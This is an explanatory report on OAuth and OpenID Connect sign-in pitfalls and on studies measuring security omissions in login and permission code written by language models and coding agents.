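Google uses the name hd for both the token claim described above and an optional parameter in the sign-in request. The parameter is meant to favour accounts from one domain when the user chooses an account. If an agent adds hd=larkfield.example to the request, a developer who tries the sign-in button will see Larkfield accounts and may conclude that the restriction works.

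The request passes through the visitor's browser, where the visitor can change it. Google warns developers, "Don't rely on this UI optimization to control who can access your app". It tells them to check the claim in the returned token, which a visitor can't alter without breaking Google's signature. Google's separate technical reference describes the same parameter without this warning. The entry for the claim does say that developers must check it, but an agent that looked up only the parameter could miss the rule.

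A user of Directus, a tool for managing the contents of databases, asked about this problem in a GitHub discussion, *Does Directus validate hd parameter in returned ID token for OAuth2 SSO?* The user had added the `hd` parameter to the settings, and the sign-in button led straight to the company's login screen, but this didn't show whether Directus checked the returned claim. To find out, someone would have to read the code or try an account from outside the company.

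Using Google's own library doesn't remove the need for this check. Google lists what its verification functions for Java, Node.js and PHP examine: the signature, audience, issuer and expiry. The developer has to compare the hosted domain separately, and the comparison has to treat a missing claim as a failure. The following version looks careful but admits Ben:

```
if token.hd is present and token.hd != "larkfield.example":
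    reject the token
```

Ben's token has no hosted domain (hd) claim, so the program skips the comparison, much as OpenFGA skipped its audience check when the setting was empty. An agent could write this version while fixing a crash. The commented-out comparison in Google's Python sample reads the claim directly, so if a developer uncomments it, signing in with a personal account causes an error that the sample doesn't handle. Checking first that the claim is present stops the error but lets in every personal account. The correct condition is that hd equals larkfield.example, which is false when the claim is missing.

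### Domains of defunct companies

A hosted domain can change owners. In January 2025, Dylan Ayrey, who runs Truffle Security, reported in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* that buying the expired domain of a closed company gave access to former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and several HR systems, which held tax documents and social security numbers. Google accounts created on the domain after the purchase had the same email addresses and hosted domain as the old ones, so a service that checked only those two claims couldn't tell them apart.

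Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale and assumed an average of ten employees per company and ten services per employee, which gives ten million accounts. The calculation does not account for Ayrey's own estimate that only half of startups use Google Workspace. The total also includes services that look users up by subject and accounts that the companies deleted before closing. The test on the purchased domain is much stronger evidence than this total.

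Google first closed Ayrey's report as "Won't fix" and classed it as fraud and abuse. It reopened the report in December 2024, after a security conference accepted Ayrey's talk, and paid a $1,337 reward. Ayrey understood that a fix was coming, but Google told the news site SecurityWeek that none was needed (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*). In Google's view, companies should delete their data at outside services before they shut down, and those services should identify users by the sub claim.

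Ayrey objects that the subject isn't stable. He quotes an unnamed engineer at a large technology company, who said that the subject changes in about 0.04% of Google logins, affecting hundreds of that company's users in a week. At that rate, a service would fail to recognise the user in 400 of every million logins, which would be a good reason for a product team to prefer email addresses. Google replied that it had no evidence of such changes. According to its documentation, a subject never changes and Google never reuses one.

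In *Are millions of accounts vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw?*, Warren Parad, who works for the login software vendor Authress, sides with Google. Parad argues that if someone recreates a company's Workspace, the new accounts receive new subjects, so a service that looks users up by subject will not open the old records. Kaspersky's *Attack on Google OAuth using abandoned domains* repeats the claim that the subject changes for a small number of users but adds no measurements.

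The published evidence favours Google, because its guarantee is documented and the evidence against it is one figure from an anonymous engineer. The engineer may still have seen something real. Truffle's 2023 article explains that two different Google accounts can send the same email address at different times. A service that identifies people by email would record the second account as the same user with a changed subject. Nobody has shown that this explains the 0.04%, but if it does, the service should stop and question those logins.

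However, a stable subject would protect only the old personal accounts. Many services let anyone with the right domain join the company's shared workspace, so a stranger who owns the domain could join as a new member with a new subject. Ayrey says that many of these services then show the new member a full list of users. Ayrey therefore asked Google for two identifiers, one for the user and one for the organisation. Google's answer about the subject addresses the first request, but Google's tokens identify the organisation only by its domain name and have no equivalent of Microsoft's permanent tenant identifier. Without one, a service can protect the workspace by requiring an invitation, as Truffle recommended in 2023.

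This poses little risk to Larkfield's dashboard as long as Larkfield keeps its domain. The outside services Larkfield uses are more exposed, because they may still hold the company's data after it shuts down.

### Applications open to every tenant

Microsoft's permanent identifier helps only if the application checks it. Developers register an application with Microsoft as either single-tenant or multi-tenant. A single-tenant application accepts accounts from its own organisation. A multi-tenant application can receive valid tokens for users from any organisation, so its code has to restrict which of them can sign in.

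Applications often lacked a rule for which tenants' users could sign in. In March 2023, the cloud security company Wiz reported that about 25% of the multi-tenant applications it had scanned let in users from any tenant. TechTarget's *Wiz warns of exposed multi-tenant apps in Azure AD* (2023) put the number of exposed applications at nearly 1,300. Wiz's *BingBang* doesn't explain how the scan excluded applications that were open on purpose, so the share left open by mistake may be lower than 25%.

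Several of the exposed applications were Microsoft's own. One controlled content on Bing, and the researchers used it to change a search result as a harmless test. Another could send newsletters from a trusted Microsoft address, and a third managed more than four exabytes of internal files. Microsoft began fixing the Bing application the day Wiz reported it.

Many applications of this kind used a feature of Microsoft's cloud that adds a login at the click of a button. Wiz calls the result "Shared Responsibility confusion", because the feature checks that a token is valid but leaves the application's owner to decide who may enter. Microsoft's *Guidance on Potential Misconfiguration of Authorization of Multi-Tenant Applications* (2023) confirms that the feature "by default only provides authentication". A developer who clicks the button, much like one who asks an agent to "add Sign in with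 Google", gets a working login that still lacks a rule about who may enter.

The problem continued after Microsoft's first repairs. In *Consent & Compromise*, Bernard (2025) examined 1,406 Microsoft sites that used Entra ID and found 176 multi-tenant applications, including 22 internal ones that exposed data to an outsider. Most of the 176 looked restricted because they sent visitors to a login page for Microsoft's own tenant, but the choice of login page was a setting in the visitor's browser, so it gave no more protection than Google's domain hint. Bernard suspects that many of the developers didn't know their application was multi-tenant, because one team registers an application and another writes its code. His employer, Eye Security, found the same weakness at 2% of its clients.

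### Changeable email addresses and nOAuth

Restricting sign-in by tenant doesn't stop an application from opening the wrong account for a user it was right to admit. In June 2023 Descope, a company that sells login software, published a flaw of this kind called nOAuth. An administrator of any Microsoft tenant could give a user any email address, and Microsoft didn't check that the tenant owned the address's domain. The address then appeared in a token that Microsoft had correctly signed. An application that looked users up by email could give the holder of that token somebody else's account.

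The owner of that account didn't need to use Microsoft. Many services offer several sign-in buttons and merge accounts that have the same email address, so an account opened with Google could be exposed through the Microsoft button. Descope tested hundreds of websites and applications and found "quite a few" vulnerable, including a design application with millions of monthly users. Two suppliers of login systems also merged accounts without further checks, which exposed all their customers that offered Microsoft sign-in.

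The remedy is to identify users by issuer and subject, the pair of identifiers from the previous section. In Entra ID, the subject is different for each application, so for data that several applications share, Microsoft recommends the tenant identifier together with the user's object identifier (oid), which also stays the same through any change to the person's identity. An application can still merge accounts if it first confirms that the user controls the email address. Eric Woodruff, of the identity security company Semperis, found that this check was common among applications that resisted the attack.

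Woodruff also measured how many applications remained vulnerable. He started with 1,017 applications in Microsoft's gallery, tested the 104 that let anyone sign up, and reported in June 2025 that nine (roughly 9%) were vulnerable. He tested another 38 in October and November 2025 and found two more, bringing the total to 11 of 142 (about 8%). These weren't random samples, because he left it to others to test applications that require a sales call or an invitation.

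They also don't support a reliable total of vulnerable services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* (2025) gave a figure of at least 15,000. Woodruff later wrote that any such number is guesswork, because estimates of the number of online business applications range from 70,000 to more than 300,000.

### Provider flaws or developers' errors

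Microsoft regards both problems as errors by the relying party. Its *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications* (2023) calls the use of email addresses for authorization "an insecure anti-pattern" and tells developers never to do it. Considerable evidence supports this view. Microsoft's documentation already advised against using the address as an identifier before Descope's report, as Descope acknowledges, and applications that followed the advice were safe. Parad makes the same argument for Google.

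The other side argues that a provider shouldn't sign a statement it hasn't verified. CrowdStrike's *Adversaries Can "Log In with Microsoft"* blames Microsoft for letting anyone with an Azure AD account change its email attribute to any address. CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft in security software. Woodruff adds that a vulnerable application's customers can't protect themselves, because their own login rules, including any second-factor requirement, don't apply when an attacker signs in through another tenant.

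Microsoft's fixes show how much a provider can do to protect applications from their developers' mistakes. After Wiz's report, Microsoft stopped issuing access tokens to clients that weren't registered in the relevant tenant. It made this change for more than 99% of customer applications, which protected them even if their own check was faulty. After Descope's report, it began omitting unverified email addresses from tokens for most applications, and by default for any registered after June 2023. In November 2025, Woodruff asked Microsoft to eliminate unverified addresses altogether. Microsoft rated the problem moderate, while Semperis rates it severe, and closed the case without promising a change.

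For nOAuth, the relying party's error seems more basic than Microsoft's, because the token already contained the correct identifier. The case against Google over defunct domains is stronger, because developers can't check an organisation identifier that Google doesn't issue. An agent that adds Microsoft sign-in to an older application can't assume that the newer defaults apply. Woodruff also found vendors who wrongly believed they had fixed nOAuth in their applications.

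## What models and agents leave out when they write login code

Most of the evidence so far concerns code that human developers wrote or code with no recorded author. Few studies have examined sign-in code written by language models. One tested GPT-4 on Google's OAuth interface in 2023, and another had three coding agents build an application with social login in 2026. Two more examined password logins and user roles, which need some of the same protections. None of these studies reports results on audience checks or domain restrictions.

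### GPT-4 and Google's OAuth interface

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 48 small Java programming tasks. Each task required one of five security interfaces, ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. The researchers sent every prompt 30 times because a model's answers vary.

Six of the tasks used Google's OAuth interface. Three involved signing users in, and the other three involved getting permission to use a person's Google Drive, calendar or contacts. One prompt told the model to "integrate Google Single-Sign-On for user authentication into a web application" and said the application was already registered with Google and had a client ID, a client secret and a return address. The prompts deliberately contained no hints about security, so they resemble "add Sign in with Google", except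 that they asked for a new program, not a change to an existing one.

Only 58 of the 180 responses to the six prompts (32%) compiled into a runnable program. GPT-4 often got the names of the necessary libraries wrong. The first response compiled for only one of the six prompts.

The 58 programs included 30 sign-ins, of which 19 used plain OAuth, 10 used OpenID Connect, and one used no authentication interface. The researchers scored only the OAuth programs, which left 19 sign-ins and 28 permission requests. They searched the code by hand for seven kinds of misuse, taken from their earlier review of developers' mistakes. Three developers with security expertise each checked a share of the results and agreed with all of them.

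Every one of the 47 programs misused the interface.

| Misuse | Sign-in (19) | Permission (28) | All (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state value | 19 | 28 | 47 |
| No PKCE | 19 | 28 | 47 |
| No check of the provider's identity | 19 | 28 | 47 |
| Application's secret in the code or a local file | 19 | 28 | 47 |
| Access token stored locally without protection | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Connection without explicit security settings | 16 | 3 | 19 |

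The seventh misuse, an insecure type of OAuth flow, did not occur. GPT-4 always used the flow that returns a one-time code, as Larkfield's dashboard does.

The missing state value is the most important of these results because the programs had neither of the other two protections that current guidance accepts against forged replies. None of the 47 programs used PKCE, and plain OAuth has no nonce. On the dashboard, omitting the state value could leave Ana working in somebody else's account.

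Some of the other rows are more debatable. The prompts supplied a client secret, and PKCE is recommended rather than required for a web application that has one. The paper says that an application must authenticate the provider but doesn't explain what a passing program would contain. It also treats a secret in a local file the same as one written into the source code, although source code is usually copied more widely. Removing these criteria wouldn't change the total, because all 47 programs lack the state value, which is enough to put them on the list.

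None of the 47 programs included a state value, but the sample is small. If GPT-4 included one 6% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 47 independent programs (0.94^47 ≈ 0.05). These programs were not independent, because they came from one model and six similar prompts. The result is good evidence of how GPT-4 used this particular interface, but weak evidence about models in general.

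GPT-4 also did worse than the developers whose sites Li and Mitchell examined in 2015, when 48 of 102 sites lacked a state value or an equivalent. The comparison unfairly favors the developers, though, because their sites were popular and finished, while nobody had reviewed or tested GPT-4's programs.

Two decisions limit what the study can show about silent omissions. The researchers ignored the explanations that GPT-4 wrote alongside its code. In some hashing tasks, the code used an outdated function while the explanation recommended a safer one. GPT-4 may have given similar warnings about sign-in, in which case those omissions weren't silent. The researchers also required only that a program compile, so they didn't establish that anyone could sign in with it.

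The researchers excluded the ten OpenID Connect programs as outside the study's scope. Only those programs were designed to identify a user with an ID token, so only they could have revealed a missing audience, issuer or nonce check. The researchers published all of GPT-4's responses, so somebody could still score the excluded programs.

The results are also old. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Unlike a coding agent, the model wrote each answer in a single step and could not run its code and correct it.

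### Three agents build a family app and a game

DryRun Security, which sells a tool for finding security flaws in code, tested coding agents under more realistic conditions. It released *The Agentic Coding Security Report* in March 2026, according to TechIntelPro (2026). Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes the test.

The agents were Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini with 2.5 Pro. Each built a web application for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and an online racing game with player accounts and high scores. They worked from product descriptions with no security guidance. They delivered each feature as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a team can review before accepting them.

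DryRun's own tool scanned all 30 pull requests as the agents submitted them. It also scanned each complete application before and after the work, for 38 scans in all. The scans reported 143 security issues, and 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%) contained at least one.

| Issues in the complete application | Before the work | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family app | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
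| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The final versions contained 53 issues in total, far fewer than 143. Agents may have fixed some problems before the final versions, and the larger total may count the same weakness more than once if several scans found it. The family app also had nine issues before the agents started, and Codex finished with eight. The findings by type are more informative than these totals.

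In the family app, all three agents made the same two mistakes with social login, which lets users sign in with an account from an outside provider. They left out the state value and linked accounts insecurely. GPT-4 had also left out the state value, but these agents used newer models and could work on an application over many steps. The evidence is limited, because this was the only app with social login and each agent built it once. Help Net Security doesn't mention whether DryRun looked for a nonce or PKCE before it counted a missing state value as a flaw.

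Account linking connects a provider's login to an existing account in the application. The agents may have relied on unverified email addresses, as in the nOAuth cases, but the article doesn't describe what made their linking insecure.

Each agent also left a different login flaw in the finished family app. Codex's version had a bypass involving temporary tokens, and Claude's had one that involved turning off two-factor authentication. Gemini's was still open to cross-site request forgery during social login, which a state value prevents. The article lists this forgery flaw in the final version only for Gemini, so Codex and Claude may have fixed it in later pull requests.

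The game had a problem with the tokens that keep players signed in. The server signs such a token with a secret and later accepts any token that carries a valid signature. All three agents wrote code that used a built-in secret if the operator hadn't supplied one. A simplified version (not code from the test) might look like this:

```
secret = settings.TOKEN_SECRET or "development-secret"
```

If the operator forgets the setting, sign-in works normally, but anyone who knows the built-in value can create a valid token for any player. As with OpenFGA's empty audience setting, a safer program would refuse to start.

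DryRun also found that code from more than one agent used refresh tokens that nobody could revoke. An application uses a refresh token to renew a session without asking the user to sign in again. If Larkfield's dashboard had this flaw, the company could stop Ben from signing in after he left, but a refresh token on his laptop might keep an old session going.

### Checks that exist but don't run

Broken access control was the most widespread problem in DryRun's test. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, uses this name for missing or ineffective authorization checks. All three agents produced such flaws in both applications. Most were in endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts one kind of request) that carried out sensitive or destructive operations without checking who sent the request. Claude introduced one of these flaws in the game's first pull request, and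 it was still there at the end.

In two other cases, the agents wrote the protection but did not connect it. All three games checked the player's session correctly on ordinary requests, but none of the final versions checked it when a browser opened a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the browser and server can exchange messages at any time. Every codebase also contained code to limit how often someone could send requests, but no agent had switched it on.

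Suppose an agent adds a live list of incoming orders to Larkfield's dashboard. The page may require a session while the WebSocket that delivers the orders accepts connections from anyone. A reviewer who searches the code for a session check will find one, and an employee who tries the page will see it work, but neither result shows that the WebSocket is protected.

The agents wrote a session check but did not apply it to every way into the application, much like the agent that protects 78 of 80 routes. They could write the check and had identified the need for one, so this does not fully match either of the failures described earlier. A general instruction to "check the session" might not have changed the result, because the agents already did that for ordinary requests. Naming the WebSocket in the instruction might have, but DryRun's test did not compare different prompts.

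In the game, the pull request that added player accounts and saved games produced the largest group of findings for every agent. These findings included the built-in secrets, faulty session handling, and responses that revealed which usernames existed. DryRun traced most of the serious flaws in the finished games to design choices the agents made during this task.

DryRun has a commercial interest in these results because its report recommends scanning every pull request, which is what its product does. The test had no comparison group of human developers, and Help Net Security doesn't mention anyone confirming the findings by hand. DryRun says its tool found 88% of the flaws planted in four test applications in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

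False alarms can inflate such totals considerably. In the University of Turku master's thesis *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) had to discard between 26% and 48% of the warnings from two other scanners, depending on which model wrote the code. DryRun's tool works differently, so those percentages don't apply to its results. A missing state value or an unprotected WebSocket is fairly easy to confirm by reading the code, which makes these findings more credible than the total of 143.

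### Password logins and user roles

Khan tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five tasks, including a login and a system of user roles. Each model attempted each task five times, producing 75 programs. The prompts described the required functions but not the security requirements. The models answered in a single step, so the study tested models, not coding agents. The login task required handling credentials and session tokens without an outside identity provider.

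After removing the false alarms, Khan had the following numbers of confirmed findings from the code scanners.

| Model | Login | User roles | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 27 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 6 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 19 | 21 |
| **Total** | **12** | **52** | **107** |

User roles account for nearly half of the 52 findings, and Khan concludes that models have difficulty with the layered rules that a system with many users requires. The findings are weak evidence for this, because more than three-quarters of all 52 were passwords or other credentials in the source code. A scanner can recognise a password in code much more easily than it can detect that a payroll page should be closed to drivers, so the total doesn't show how many permission checks were missing.

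A second test ran the programs and sent them large numbers of automatically generated requests. It found 16 problems in the parts that anyone could reach, but it revealed little about permissions. In the programs with user roles, only an administrator could create accounts, and the testing tool started without an account, so it couldn't test what an ordinary user could do after signing in.

All three models let only administrators create accounts, an access rule that nobody had stated, so models don't always leave such rules out. Khan notes that they added functions for managing users although the prompt hadn't requested any. The request for user roles may have encouraged the restriction. But the same programs often contained the administrator's password in plain text, so anyone who could read the code might have been able to get around the restriction.

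Khan also tested 30 of the 75 programs by hand, taking the three with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most from each task. This sample can show which types of flaw occur but not how common they are. DeepSeek's programs had the most serious flaws, including cases where one user could reach another's data. They were also the most likely to run without changes. All 25 did, compared with 22 of Gemini's 25. DeepSeek's longer programs explain part of its higher total of confirmed scanner findings, but it still had about eight per thousand lines, compared with about four for Gemini.

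*The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code* (Dora, Lunkad and colleagues, 2025) gave models more help by explicitly asking for security. Its prompts requested a login system for an online shop that followed "industry-standard security practices", without listing them. The study checked the code from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 against a checklist.

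Only Gemini's code locked an account after repeated failed logins, and only Grok's limited the number of attempts from one IP address. Only Claude's code verified email addresses and protected forms against cross-site request forgery. None of the five models included a second login factor. At least one model could therefore write each of the first four protections, but the others left them out despite the general request for security.

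Parts of the checklist are debatable. It counts a password that never expires as a weakness, although Dora and colleagues themselves cite advice from NIST, the US standards agency, against forcing regular changes. Many items also matter less for "Sign in with Google", where Google stores the password, handles failed attempts and can require a second factor. Protection against cross-site request forgery, which one model in five included, is more relevant because, like the state value, it ties a request to the browser that started it.

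*The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* (2026), a blog post about Codex and Claude Code, describes a similar test second-hand. Neither agent limited login attempts without being told to, and both accepted one-character passwords. However, both scrambled stored passwords with functions designed for that purpose. If the account is accurate, the agents met one unstated requirement of a password login and missed others in the same piece of code.

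### Which sign-in checks anyone has measured

The password studies can't show how models handle tokens from an outside sign-in provider. The table lists the main checks for this kind of sign-in alongside the two tests that included it.

| Check | GPT-4's 47 OAuth programs | DryRun's three agents |
|---|---|---|
| State value | Missing from all | Missing from every social login |
| PKCE | Missing from all | Not reported |
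| Safe storage of the application's secret | Missing from all | Not reported |
| Safe account linking | Not measured | Faulty in every social login |
| No built-in secret for session tokens | Not measured | Failed in all three games |
| Session check on every route and connection | Not measured | Incomplete for all three agents |
| ID token's signature, issuer and expiry | Not measured | Not reported |
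| ID token's audience | Not measured | Not reported |
| Nonce comparison | Not measured | Not reported |
| Account lookup by issuer and subject | Not measured | Not reported |
| Full return address, no open redirector | Not measured | Not reported |
| Protection against confusing two providers | Not measured | Not reported |
| Restriction to a domain or tenant | Not measured | Not reported |

No public study appears to have measured how often coding agents omit the audience check or a domain restriction. In Larkfield's case, the first omission would open the dashboard to the shoe shop's token, and the second would open it to anyone with a Google account.

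The results for the state value don't show how often login code omits the audience check or the hosted domain check. A library may check the audience even when no line in the program appears to do so. Google's verification functions, for example, compare the audience but not the hosted domain, so an agent that uses them could satisfy one rule and miss the other. The omission rates for these two checks could therefore be far apart, and either could differ from the rate for the state value.

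Measuring domain restrictions would also require different prompts. The 2023 prompts asked for sign-in with Google accounts in general, and DryRun's products were for families and players, so admitting people from any domain was probably correct in every case. A missing domain check is an omission only if the request or the existing code implies that some people should not have access, as the word "staff" does at Larkfield.

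The nearest thing to an admission rule in these results is an "invite bypass" in Gemini's version of the family app. The name suggests that the app had invitations and someone could get in without one. If so, the app had an admission rule that didn't work, which is a different fault from leaving the rule out.

Even for the state value, the studies measured only part of the problem. Mousavi and colleagues only had to check whether the value was present, because no program contained one. Newer models may include it more often, and tests of their code would then also need to check whether the server compares it with the stored value. Fett and colleagues trace attacks to incorrect use of the value as well as to its omission. The published results also don't record what the agents told their users, so an agent that warned of a missing check would get the same score as one that didn't.

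There is even less evidence on the newest models. In *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in October that Claude and GPT-6 led a ranking of models by code security in general, and that progress was coming "slowly". The most recent models with published results on social login are Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those results come from DryRun's one family app.

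## Missing permission checks in whole applications built by agents

Once Ana has signed in, the dashboard has confirmed who she is and that Larkfield allows her to use it. It must still check which pages, orders and payroll records she may open, on every request.

### Where permission checks belong

A route check decides whether a request may perform an action. Before the server exports the payroll, it should confirm that the request belongs to a valid session and that the user's role permits the export. The check has to run on the server because visitors control whatever runs in their own browsers, so a driver can still send the export request even if the page hides the payroll button.

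An ownership check controls a single record. Suppose Larkfield also lets customers sign in to follow their deliveries. Every customer may use the route that shows an order, so a route check lets them all through. The server then has to confirm that the order belongs to the customer who is asking for it:

```
order = find_order(requested_number)
refuse the request unless order.customer_id == session.user_id
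```

Without the second line, the page still works for every honest customer, but any customer can read the others' orders.

Some applications let the browser query the database directly, with no server program in between to check permissions. The database then needs a row rule for each table, which developers call row-level security. A correct rule limits queries to the rows the current user may see and blocks changes to rows the user may not edit.

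Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define broken access control in a way that covers all three checks. Let *Q* be the set of requests that someone could send to an application. The intended policy *P* allows or denies each request, and *P*ᶜ is the decision that the code actually makes. The code can then be wrong in two ways:

Vulnerable = { *q* ∈ *Q* : *P*(*q*) = deny ∧ *P*ᶜ(*q*) = allow }

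Over-restricted = { *q* ∈ *Q* : *P*(*q*) = allow ∧ *P*ᶜ(*q*) = deny }

For a faulty version of Larkfield's dashboard, four requests might come out as follows.

| Request | What Larkfield intends | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll clerk opens the payroll | Allow | Allow | Correct |
| A driver opens the payroll | Deny | Allow | Vulnerable |
| A contractor opens an order assigned to them | Allow | Deny | Over-restricted |
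| A stranger without a session opens an order | Deny | Deny | Correct |

A contractor who can't open an order will complain, but a driver who can open the payroll may never mention it.

Anyone with the code can work out what it allows, but the intended policy is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues point out that applications rarely document it and that the source code is often its only real specification. If an agent wrote that code and left out a check, there is often no other record that the check was intended.

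### An audit of 200 deployed applications

The largest study of this problem is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, which covers applications that people built mainly by prompting an agent. Nobody labels such applications reliably, so the researchers looked for the settings folder that Claude Code leaves behind and for a line that Lovable, a platform for building websites from written descriptions, puts in its pages. They then narrowed the collection in several steps.

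| Applied filter | Remaining |
|---|---|
| GitHub repositories with traces of either agent | 74,800 |
| Documented applications or tools of a plausible size | 38,078 |
| AI made the first commit, and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
| Working public address | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

A commit is a saved set of changes. The rule about the first commit excludes older projects that an agent joined later.

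Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audited each of the 200 applications. Each agent ran with two sets of security instructions, producing four reports per application and 11,150 raw findings in total. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 findings. Another agent traced whether outside input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless probe of the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each of these and kept the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both considered exploitable.

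| Category | Vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| All ten categories | 1,186 | 100% | 91.0% |

Injection means that a visitor's input changes what a sensitive operation, such as a database query, does. Authentication failures are missing or ineffective checks of identity and sessions. The published categories don't separate sign-in with an outside provider from password logins, so it's impossible to tell from them how many applications lacked an audience check or a domain restriction.

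Broken access control was the most common category and one of the more serious. The researchers rated 268 of its 339 vulnerabilities (79%) high or critical, compared with 66% of all vulnerabilities. Of the 339, 261 (77%) were in backend (server-side) code, where route and ownership checks belong.

Larger applications had more vulnerabilities in total but fewer per line of code. Those with at most 5,000 lines averaged about two each, and those with more than 20,000 lines averaged about twelve. The rate per thousand lines fell from 0.85 to 0.22. The total matters more to an owner, since one unprotected route can expose a whole table of customer records.

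### How far the audit's numbers reach

Language models did most of the searching, so the audit could have missed flaws or reported false ones. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's reports and found no flaws that it had missed. With only 20 applications, that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application with deliberate weaknesses. Those flaws are public, which may have helped the models, but the test included some published after the models' training data ended.

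The human reviewers are the main protection against false findings, and they agreed closely with each other. But they were outsiders who usually had to judge whether an access was improper without a written policy. This is easy when a healthcare site exposes its customers' details, as in one reported case, but harder when an application shows members' names to other members, because the owner may have intended that.

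One of the auditing agents, Claude Code, had also written many of the applications. If it overlooks the same problem when writing and when auditing, the count will be too low, though the second agent should catch some of those cases.

The selection of applications limits the results more than the detection does. All the code was open source and came from projects associated with two agents. The main findings were similar for both groups, but other agents may behave differently. The 90% rule also excluded every project with a substantial amount of human-written code. Half of the projects in the larger collection went from first to last commit in just over eight days. The 91% figure therefore describes applications that agents built quickly with little human help, which differs from Larkfield's case, where developers review an agent's changes to a dashboard they already know.

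### Five agents and the same three applications

The audit could not compare agents directly, because each application had a different purpose and nobody controlled the prompts. In December 2025, the security company Tenzai ran a smaller test in which it gave Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Replit and Devin identical prompts for three web applications, producing 15 codebases. Tenzai used a product it sells for finding vulnerabilities in the test.

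Tenzai's own account is in the programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026). The prompts specified the required functions and technologies but gave no security instructions. Tenzai searched the resulting applications with three code scanners and two hacking agents, and people verified every finding. The total in Tenzai's summary is 70 vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reported 69.

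None of the 15 applications contained an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. SQL injection makes a visitor's input part of a database command, while cross-site scripting runs it as code in other visitors' browsers. Both have long been among the best-known web vulnerabilities.

The agents did much worse on authorization. They handled basic requirements reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". The prompts contained no security advice, but they apparently did describe who could do what, so in some of these failures the agents broke stated rules rather than leaving out unstated ones. The summary doesn't give the number of authorization flaws or separate the two kinds of failure.

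Other failures are better examples of unstated requirements. SecurityWeek reported that four of the five agents built shops that accepted orders for a negative quantity, because the prompt hadn't specified that an order must be positive. Three allowed products with a negative price. The applications almost entirely lacked protection against cross-site request forgery and limits on login attempts, and Tenzai found that in nearly all cases the agents "didn't even try" to add such controls.

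Tenzai hoped to find out which agent was the most secure. Its researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin that there was no real winner and that all the agents did "a pretty bad job" (*Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*). With three applications per agent, the test could have detected only large differences between them.

### Why agents avoid injection more easily

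According to Tenzai, agents do well when a type of flaw has a well-defined, general defence. The defence against SQL injection is the parameterized query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. It works the same way in a shoe shop's application as in a hospital's. For cross-site scripting, the agents often failed to clean the input, but they used the framework (the application's ready-made foundation) in the normal way, and the framework made the input harmless.

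Permissions have no such general defence. *ABSENTIA* (Arlindo L., 2026) describes injection as a flow of untrusted input into a dangerous operation, and authorization as a relation that determines who may act on what. A programmer can stop the flow without knowing anything about the business, but the relation differs in every application, and the same access may be a serious flaw in one and normal in another. A framework can't supply the rule that drivers may see delivery addresses but not salaries.

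Tenzai's own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Protection against forged requests and limits on login attempts also have standard solutions that hardly vary between applications, yet the agents left them out. The reason seems to be that, unlike parameterized queries, these protections have to be added separately. An agent that writes a database query in the usual modern style protects it without thinking about security, but the usual way of writing a login form doesn't include a limit on attempts.

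A test of newer models supports the same conclusion. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application, then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. The prompts named the features but did not specify the security settings. According to the full report from Amplifying, Claude Code scored 96% and Codex 92% with FastAPI, a Python framework. With Next.js, a JavaScript framework, they scored 73% and 75%. Scores differed by about 20 points between frameworks and by at most four between agents. The test used only two repositories, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

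If this pattern holds for "Sign in with Google", agents will probably leave out the hosted-domain comparison more often than the audience check, which Google's verification functions perform.

Tenzai's clean result on injection doesn't extend to all vibe-coded applications, since the 200-application audit found injection flaws in 54% of its sample. OWASP's injection category covers more than the two flaws Tenzai reported on. Tenzai also chose the technologies, and its applications were new, while many in the audit had been repeatedly repaired and extended.

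### Simple ownership checks and complex permissions

Newer evidence suggests that agents now handle the simplest permission rules fairly well. *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) reports that the vendor Xint published a study of 28 codebases in July 2026. Twenty-seven were small applications that five recent Anthropic and OpenAI models had built from scratch. The other was a large, long-established content management system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

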